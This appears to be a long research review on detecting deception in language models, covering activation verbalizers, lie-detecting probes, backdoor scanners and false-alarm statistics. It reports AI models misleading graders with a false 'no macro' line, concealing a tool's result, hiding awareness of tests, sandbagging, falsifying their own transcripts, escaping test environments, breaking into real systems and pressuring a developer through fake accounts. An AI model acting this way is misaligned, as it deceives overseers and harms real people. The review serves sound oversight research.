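Anthropic used the method while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of that model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the one obvious cue, and long before the first Russian word. The model still replied in Russian when the message mentioned champagne instead of vodka. The auditors suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Although this case did not involve deception, it is one of the better tests of the method because the auditors could confirm the cause independently.

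Another case did look like deception. The auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different result. Its system prompt included a note that users could not see the tool's output, but also an instruction to report results accurately.

According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The descriptions referred to deception and an incorrect result at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the mismatch as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active from the original problem onwards, and the model attended to them more strongly than to the tool's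 result. The graph did not test whether the model meant to mislead.

If that reading is right, there was no intention to deceive for a monitor to find in the second stage of dormancy, before the answer. The reply was still misleading about what the tool had returned, so under the broadest definition of deception, a detector should have raised an alarm.

### Awareness of a test

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, in which case a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Recognising the test then triggers good behaviour, as "2023" in the prompt does for the code model. Auditors can notice this recognition when the model mentions it in its written reasoning, but a model can represent that it is being tested without writing it down.

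One of Anthropic's tests examines whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning a test, but descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each, and had another model judge whether it showed awareness of a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested in them. It also flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set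 of programming tasks, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

In another comparison, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using the model for programming. Both were conversations about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took that 4% as a rough noise level and found flag rates above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

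The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they changed things that ought to affect the belief. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

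This is decent evidence that the measure rises and falls with the belief, but the percentages are hard to interpret. Any one of the 50 descriptions can flag a transcript, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per description would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss a lot. If the revealing part takes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. In the blackmail test, the model's own text mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, and even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written remark gave no sign of it.

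### Asking an activation a question

An auditor who suspects something specific might prefer to ask about it directly. They can do this with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Developers train the oracle on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know, for example because an earlier instruction told the model what to talk about. This training requires labelled data, but not labelled examples of deception.

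Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizer into an oracle and found that it beat one made directly from Opus 4.6. A simpler preparation, in which the model learns to reproduce the text just before the activation, often did about as well with less computation. Rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. The oracles also made up answers with great confidence. For example, one explained a deliberately poor answer about electronic locks with a story about memorable brand names.

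An auditor's question can suggest its own answer. If the auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess yes. A description that mentions Russian when no one asked about it is stronger evidence, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer to start with unprompted descriptions.

Reading a 10,000-token transcript in this way would take 5 million tokens of output, at about 500 tokens per description, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler readout called the J++ lens, an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how each output number responds to a small change in each input number. The original lens averages these tables over many positions to get one linear map per layer, which converts an activation into a list of related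 tokens. The newer version groups similar activations first and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as an early result. A list of tokens is also much less specific than a paragraph, which has both benefits and drawbacks.

### Finding a hidden goal

The model with a secret goal of pleasing reward models was first used in a blind audit in March 2025, before Lindsey and colleagues traced its circuits. Its makers had taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. They gave it to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. After an open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

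The three teams with access to the training data found the answer, but the fourth team did not. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, adds that the fourth team could only prompt the model through the ordinary interface. In Anthropic's account, the breakthrough came when a team found the few training documents that described the biases. The team could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

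The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model biases. Anthropic later entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and found the crucial documents equally well. This weakened the initial impression that the autoencoder had extracted knowledge the model was concealing.

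The autoencoder did better than searching the data when the task was to start from a strange answer and find its cause. Searching for an omelette recipe that includes chocolate returns only more recipes. But some of the autoencoder features active while the model wrote such a recipe represented reward-model biases, and switching them on and off changed whether the chocolate appeared.

Simpler methods also worked. The model had learned to conceal its secret when writing as the assistant, but not when the auditors made it write the user's side of the conversation, where it sometimes produced pointed questions about its own motives. It also revealed part of the secret when the auditors started its answer with text that looked like private notes.

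The experiment had only four teams, too few to rank the methods, and there may be no small set of documents that explains real misalignment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with automated auditors that had no access to the training data. They built the auditor agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original study, and they let it talk to the target and use various tools. They trained both the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the documents about the biases.

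| Auditor's tools, without training data | Audits that found the hidden goal |
|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | 12–15% |
| Other tools, including sparse autoencoders | Less than 3% |

In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

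This is a real improvement on a hard version of the task, though the better auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target, so its weights already encoded some information from the documents. This advantage is fair because a developer auditing its own model would have it too. The result also depends on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on activations two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never reward models in general, while those from one placed just before the midpoint did mention reward models. An auditor who didn't know the goal would not know which layer to choose.

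The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. They settled the new rules using 22 hand-graded reports before applying them to every run. When the auditor could search the pretraining data, which contained the documents, searching was enough and the descriptions added nothing. The benchmark's only target has the problem the auditor is looking for, so the benchmark can't measure how often the same auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

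### Models that hid what they had done

Developers have begun to use these tools on misbehaviour that nobody planted. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined a training task in which the model had to write a script without macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to the script that set "No_macro_used" to true. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead the grader, but none of this appeared in the model's written output.

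This case comes closest to strategic deception of any in Anthropic's audits, because the line was false and the descriptions include both an audience and a purpose for it. The purpose is also the hardest part to verify. A verbalizer that detected "used a macro" and "claims not to have used one" could easily have added a motive that wasn't in the activations. The odd-number experiment supports the idea that descriptions can capture unspoken reasoning about rewards, but it used a different model and a toy problem.

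*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card (the developer's report on the model's testing), reports that Anthropic guarded against such inventions by treating a concept as well supported only when descriptions mentioned it consistently at several positions. The summary also covers experiments with emotion vectors, directions that researchers obtain by comparing activations on stories about characters with different feelings. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative ones made them less common. An auditor who expected distress to accompany destructive actions could therefore have been watching for the wrong signal.

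In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware, while acting, that these actions were transgressive. The model was also often aware that it was being tested but didn't mention it. These findings describe the model while it was acting, so they don't establish that a monitor could have predicted the actions from the prompt.

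Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Stan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. An automated scan checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged.

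In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better on the same test, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. The disagreement is about what the models represented internally, so behaviour alone may not resolve it.

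Before these assessments came out, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the incidents partly to lax security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm for a narrow task and their motivated reasoning, in which a model convinces itself of the conclusion that suits its task. A model that had convinced itself that a real company was part of the simulation would not be lying when it said so. If it knew otherwise, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it took destructive actions, an audit could find a mismatch between what it said and what it believed.

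In July 2026, agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report, and that METR could not query the main model involved. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

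That is a good argument for a record that the agents can't edit, but it doesn't follow that reading activations would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI stated that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier if anyone had been running it.

### What the auditors could have known in advance

An activation may exist before an answer even if nobody reads it until afterwards. In the published audits, researchers mostly started from a finished transcript and worked backwards:

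| Case | Where the revealing activation occurred | What prompted the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in Russian | In the English prompt, before the reply | The auditors had seen replies in the wrong language |
| 491 instead of 492 | At the answer itself | The auditors had seen the model ignore its tool |
| False "no macro" line | While the model was writing the script | The audit was examining training transcripts |
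| Unmentioned awareness of a test | At random points in the response | The researchers were checking finished tests |
| Goal of pleasing reward models | At the marker that opens the assistant's turn | The researchers already knew the goal |

The last case offers the clearest early warning of a hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the verbalizer to nine prompts, and the descriptions mentioned reward-model biases before the model had written anything, in some cases on prompts as general as "What is your hidden goal?" But the earlier circuit experiments had shown that this goal was active in nearly every conversation.

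A sleeper agent's trigger would be much harder to verbalize. In the first stage of dormancy, when the trigger is absent, the activations may contain nothing to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that even when the trigger is present, a model with a backdoor may be unable to put it into words, although a mechanistic method could detect it. A verbalizer might leave out a signal like the one from Gaperon's Latin phrase, which probes for French failed to recognise.

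### Two research teams change direction

The largest interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have both moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes or reading the model's reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

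They did this partly out of disappointment. Henry quotes their judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods in complex environments. Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead and he saw no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he also gave an encouraging example, Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, where simple steering had been useful in a real audit.

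*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to this position, objects that a field which judges its methods by such tasks will keep whatever scores well and lose the work that produces understanding. It argues that natural language autoencoders fail at both understanding and practical use, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor. Both complaints are accurate, but they matter less when a description only suggests where to look. In the Russian and 491 cases, the auditors checked the descriptions' suggestions against other evidence. The objection is much stronger for a monitor that has to act on a description immediately.

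Anthropic's team described a similar change a year after DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It previously focused on breaking models into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together.

This work is urgent mainly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also points to the recent incidents, whose investigation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and to the need to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour.

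Lindsey thinks the loss of readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. But when Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026, it considered them too computationally demanding for large-scale monitoring during training, and its researchers looked for independent evidence before fully trusting the autoencoders' descriptions.

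## Measuring false alarms and missed cases

Most of what a language model writes is honest, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. If 100 of 1,000,000 responses are deceptive, a detector that catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Someone who investigated every alarm would find about one deceptive response per 106 alarms, and would not see the five that the detector missed.

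The share of alarms that are genuine, known as the precision, depends on how common deception is:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of cases that are deceptive, *r* is the true-positive rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. When π is tiny, *f* matters far more than *r*. Raising *r* from 95% to 100% would add only five true alarms in this example. To make half the alarms genuine, the developer would have to cut *f* to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm for every 10,500 honest responses.

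The detector is still useful because it reduces the number of responses to check from a million to about 10,000 and misses only five deceptive ones. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a response is flagged. A slower monitor could easily check 10,000 responses, but a service that blocked every flagged response would withhold 105 honest responses for each deceptive one.

The same arithmetic applies to screening whole models, as with the checkpoint detectors Zeng and colleagues tested. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed each model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. The table assumes that one model in 1,000 is bad.

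| What the detector checks | How common bad cases are | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses (invented example) | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 1 in 106 |
| Checkpoints (Zeng and colleagues) | 1 in 1,000 | 91.4% | 9.7% | 1 in 107 |
| Fine-tuning updates (the weight-summary test) | 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 2.2% | 1 in 27 |

The checkpoint figures also rest on small samples. The 9.7% false alarm rate comes from 3 out of 31 clean checkpoints, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. One alarm in 23 would be genuine at the low end of that range, and one in 285 at the high end.

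False alarms also accumulate over the dozens of steps an agent may take to finish a task. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest steps, and its errors are independent, an honest task of 50 steps has a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, followed by the answer "No". The probe then judged from the activations whether that "No" was a lie.

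Their best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was much wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a language-model monitor did. But the researchers set each threshold using the same honest steps they tested on, so a developer who had to choose a threshold in advance might do worse. On the longer tasks, the researchers also had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to keep false alarms down.

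### What a clean record allows

A detector that has never raised a false alarm may simply not have had many chances to. If its true false-positive rate is *f*, the probability that it flags none of *n* clean models is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Microsoft's trigger scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (95% confidence bound). It caught 88% of the models with a backdoor that produces a fixed harmful output. If one model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, the share of alarms that are genuine could be anywhere from one in 235 to all of them, and 13 clean models are too few to narrow that range.

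Getting the bound below 1% requires testing 299 clean models without a false alarm. Supporting the 0.0095% rate from the first example requires about 31,500 honest responses, which a developer could collect in an afternoon. Nobody has 31,500 independently trained clean models, so the error rates of detectors that judge whole models will remain poorly known for a long time.

The formula also assumes that the clean models in the test resemble the ones the detector will meet later. This assumption failed in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which measured its detector's false-positive rate only on models trained with one recipe. Two of the clean models trained at a quarter of that recipe's learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) scored about 5% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes fixed this, and the detector then flagged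 none of the six clean models in that test while still catching every backdoored one. With only six clean models, however, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 39%.

Sometimes no suitable clean model is available. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes added weights that make a model report what it learned in fine-tuning. Two 70-billion-parameter models that had learned to underperform on purpose reported this behavior unusually often. The researchers had no benign fine-tuned version of the same model for comparison, so they couldn't conclude that the method had detected deliberate underperformance.

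Even with plenty of honest examples, a mistake in setting the threshold can change a study's main result. Apollo Research reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses in a role-playing test at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold by pooling tokens from all the honest responses instead of using one average score per response. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

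### Which lies the test contains

A true-positive rate measures detection only for the kinds of lie in the test. Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in November 2025 to cover more kinds. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, according to *Literature Review*, a blog summary of the work. The benchmark sorts lies by what they are about (the outside world or the model itself) and why the model lies (because a prompt encourages it to or because of something it learned in training).

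A model that follows an instruction to name the wrong capital city is telling an encouraged lie about the world. The benchmark includes models trained to lie about themselves, which falsely deny knowing the user's gender.

Language-model judges tended to miss lies about the model itself. A judge can check a claim about a capital city, but the transcript doesn't show whether a model that says "I don't know" actually knows. Probes trained on instructed lies often missed lies told for other reasons. Cooney and colleagues describe both probes and a method based on follow-up questions as performing near chance in many settings.

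Some of those errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. One of its datasets contains questions about hazardous subjects and counts a model as lying if it answers correctly when the question seems harmless but incorrectly when the question seems dangerous. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the responses from Llama 3.3 70B, and it disagreed with 13% of the labels on honest responses and 34% of those on lies. They aren't sure how much this affects published results, but if every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of 76.5%.

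Smith and colleagues found a different problem with an earlier version of this dataset when they ran it on Gemma. When told that a correct answer would help build a weapon, Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The rule would label this a lie, even though the model had disclosed what it was doing.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

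Cooney and colleagues compared lies caused by prompts with lies caused by training. To study prompted lies, they gave trivia questions to 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using 64 system prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

They tested four detectors. One was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. Two were probes. Apollo's averages its score over the response, and a new one called Did-You-Lie reads the activations as the model answers yes or no to whether it lied. The fourth asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the response and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours each answer. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

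To study trained lies, the researchers built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some fabricate citations on AI safety questions. Others praise the work of anyone who seems to be an Anthropic researcher, or get maths questions wrong when they are in English. All of them deny this behaviour when asked directly. Every detector that didn't use the written reasoning did much worse on these models.

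| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers kept only examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave any detector that read the reasoning an advantage.

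Apollo's probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, yet its balanced accuracy was barely better than guessing, which can happen when the threshold is in the wrong place. A detector that catches 5% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however good its ranking is. The researchers had set the threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary instructions, and most of the trained lies apparently scored below it.

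To test whether the training caused these failures or this kind of lie is just hard to detect, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions were still near chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained model.

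Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these model organisms and one of their own. They used larger probes that read many layers and tokens, and trained them on up to 152,980 transcripts. On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a gender secret and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths.

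This is good evidence that part of the drop in the earlier study came from weak detectors rather than a missing signal. The comparison isn't exact, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged and the honest denials it had not flagged. The probes also added little on these models. Simply measuring how strongly each model leaned towards admitting the lie gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their largest probe.

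They also tested the probes on lies that nobody had planted for an experiment. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and all four types of probe separated these from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. The test left out answers that a judge found partly misleading, so the result applies only to clear cases. All these probes read a finished answer, which is the third stage of dormancy.

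### Familiar lies and new ones

A detector can also fail because it has learned to recognize only one group of lies. Hopkins and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned Gemma models to say whether a transcript contained a lie, using about 5,000 examples at a time from 12 settings. They trained on half the lie types and tested on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

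Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't help with new types of lies. Detectors carried over only between similar lies. For example, one trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. Both involve pretending to lack an ability. The much larger Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked whether the transcript contained a lie.

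By contrast, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving on agents' hidden tasks with more data, up to the full training set. They used about 30 times as many examples and trained probes on activations instead of fine-tuning the model. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, and so far nobody has varied one while holding the other fixed.

A contest in July 2026 showed how much a score can depend on the test set. EleutherAI, a research group that nearly won, reports that the organisers' language-model judge had an average AUROC of 0.96 on one validation set and 0.56 on the other. After the contest, EleutherAI tested five of its own linear probes on a wider collection of lies. Each had worked very well in some settings, but each did worse than chance on at least one dataset, generally rating honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

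### What else sets off an alarm

If the deceptive examples in a test come from one model and the honest examples from another, a detector can succeed by recognising which model wrote the text. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues demonstrated this in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, using classifiers that looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in embeddings, which are lists of numbers summarising a text. The classifiers caught 89% of cases when the test mixed different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest answers came from the same model. They could also separate two sets of honest answers written by different models.

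The same study found that a trusted model reading the answers was more suspicious of wrong ones (a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion). A weak but honest model would therefore set off many false alarms. Lin and colleagues recommend testing on pairs of answers from the same model, controlling for correctness, and checking that a detector finds no difference between two honest groups. One method designed with these problems in mind checks whether a model behaves consistently across contexts. It caught 67% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate.

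Judges can also use their own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which Gemma always gave the same apology for not knowing the answer to a trivia question. Gemma did know the answer in half of them. Three judges had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, even though the replies contained no information. This is most likely because Gemma could usually answer the questions that the judge could answer. The method fails when the suspect honestly doesn't know something that the judge does.

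Asking a model whether it has a hidden goal can produce false alarms, because some ordinary models answer yes. Cooney and colleagues put such questions to Llama 3.3 70B without special training, and 17% to 27% of its answers were false confessions, depending on the set of questions. One answer, for instance, affirmed that the model had a goal it was not meant to disclose to users. For two Qwen models, at most 2.5% of the answers to one of these sets were confessions.

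A version of Llama trained to exploit the biases of reward models was no more reliable. It denied this training but said it had a secret objective to take over the world. An auditor who counted any confession as a success would have recorded a correct detection for the wrong reason. Any detector that depends on a model's self-knowledge is likely to do badly on this model.

False alarms can also be caused deliberately. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that underperformed on purpose and another tried to identify them. Probes did relatively well compared with methods that used only the models' text, but the first team trained in behaviours that made the probes raise false alarms.

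### What a detector misses

Lie detectors are likely to miss conditioned responses, because the model may not hold a belief that its response contradicts. The researchers who ran the sandbagging game thought their models probably didn't think of themselves as sandbagging, so a lie detector that doesn't flag them could be correct.

A model may also give a false account of its behaviour because it has no access to the real cause. Hopkins and colleagues used example questions to teach models that the answer marked with a star was correct, then put the star on a wrong answer. The models often chose the starred answer and gave reasons that never mentioned the star. The researchers labelled these explanations as lies. But if the part of the model that writes the explanation never receives information that the star mattered, the model is inventing a plausible reason, not hiding the real one. Training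 can't teach a model to report something about itself that it can't detect.

Confident lies are harder to catch from the output alone. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) prompted a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to conceal what it knew, then grouped its wrong answers by how much probability the model gave them. The AUROC of a detector that used only the output probabilities fell from 0.99 on the least confident group to 0.68 on the most confident, while that of a detector that used the activations stayed near 0.95. This result comes from only one model, but it supports the main argument for examining model internals.

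A reviewer can also miss a harmful change when told that the change is intended. In the weight-summary test, the harmful change was a rule that replaced web addresses with different ones. The language model reviewing the updates first flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored ones, but it flagged only one when the researchers' instructions said the redirection was intended. An attacker who could write a model's documentation could exploit this.

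Deception by omission remains almost untested. EleutherAI points out that current benchmarks need a concrete false claim to compare with a known belief. An agent that spends a week on a project and reports only the experiments that worked might never make a false claim. FAR.AI reports in *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) that training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest or better at evading detection.

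### Proving that the test model lies

To measure how many lies a detector misses, researchers need examples they know are lies. To know that a statement is a lie, they must show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore leaves out any lie that no existing method can expose, and those may be the lies that matter most.

Suppose that 100 models are lying, and their written reasoning reveals this for 60 of them. Only those 60 can go into the test. If a new detector catches 54 of them, its developers report a true-positive rate of 90%. If it catches only six of the other 40, the true-positive rate across all 100 is 60%, but nobody can measure this because nobody knows that those 40 models are lying.

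Cooney and colleagues accept this argument but offer a partial way around it. The method that verifies the belief can use different evidence from the detector under test. They established what a model believed from its written reasoning, which their probes did not score. This helps only if lies that show up in the reasoning aren't also easier to find in other evidence, and they say that question needs more research.

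The researchers also looked for the belief in tasks that use it without mentioning it. For instance, they gave the maths models a hedge fund interview puzzle that disguised a maths problem in words. On new maths questions like this, the models reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time. Memorising a denial would not by itself explain this. But the researchers had trained the models on written reasoning of this kind, so the reasoning could itself be a habit. A change in the final answer, such as choosing feminine forms in a French translation, is better evidence of the belief.

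Another option is to use lies that anyone can identify from the conversation, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did for most of their training data. If a tool's output shows that a test failed and the model says it passed, there is little doubt about what the model had reason to believe. Detectors trained this way must also work on lies that the conversation doesn't expose. The results on hidden goals are encouraging, but testing the detectors there still required models whose beliefs someone had established by other means.

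A capable model might also recognise the test. It might lie more clumsily when it thinks researchers are evaluating a detector, which would make the detector look better than it is. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this. They suggest contests in which one team trains models to evade detection and another tries to catch them, though no outside team is likely to match the computing power behind a leading model.

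How much this matters depends on what people want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues' strong hope is that a detector could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". They consider this well out of reach. Their weak hope is that a detector could be one of several auditing tools. Such a detector only has to respond to something that often accompanies harmful behaviour. Testers can check this by seeing whether it helps them catch the behaviour, without settling what the model believes.

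I find the weak hope much easier to defend, partly because some problems can be fixed without a diagnosis. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* makes this point about underperformance. A developer can train a model on correct answers until it shows its full ability, and this is worth doing whether the model was sandbagging or had just never been prompted in the right way. Training a benign model unnecessarily does little harm, whereas wrongly accusing one of deception could delay a release for months.

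### Acting on an alarm or a silence

An alarm justifies a closer look, and the base rate determines how much more it justifies. In the first example, a flagged response has about a 0.9% chance of being deceptive, up from a base rate of 0.01%. That justifies spending a minute of computing time on the response, but not concluding that the model is deceptive.

A second check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are genuine. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 deceptive responses and 100 honest ones remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are genuine. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag role-play, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. Two probes trained on the same data are likely to have this problem.

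Evidence from outside the detector is therefore the most useful. An investigator can compare an agent's report with the files it changed and the commands it ran. In a conversation, the investigator can change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour adapts, as Smith and colleagues recommend. Questioning the model in the same conversation provides weaker evidence, because a model that is maintaining a lie may well continue to do so.

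The investigator should also check what the detector responded to. In the weight-summary test, the language model flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates when the researchers removed the rows that showed the harmful rule, but it still flagged 41 when they removed the same number of other rows. A comparable check for a probe is to score honest answers from the same model on the same subject. If these score as high as the flagged answers, the alarm probably came from the subject or the model's style.

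The absence of a flag is weaker evidence of honesty than people tend to assume, because a detector may miss kinds of lies it wasn't tested on. For lies like those in the test, the absence of a flag from the detector in the first example lowers the chance that a response is deceptive from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000. If the detector catches just 10% of some new kind of lie, the chance falls only to about 1 in 11,000.

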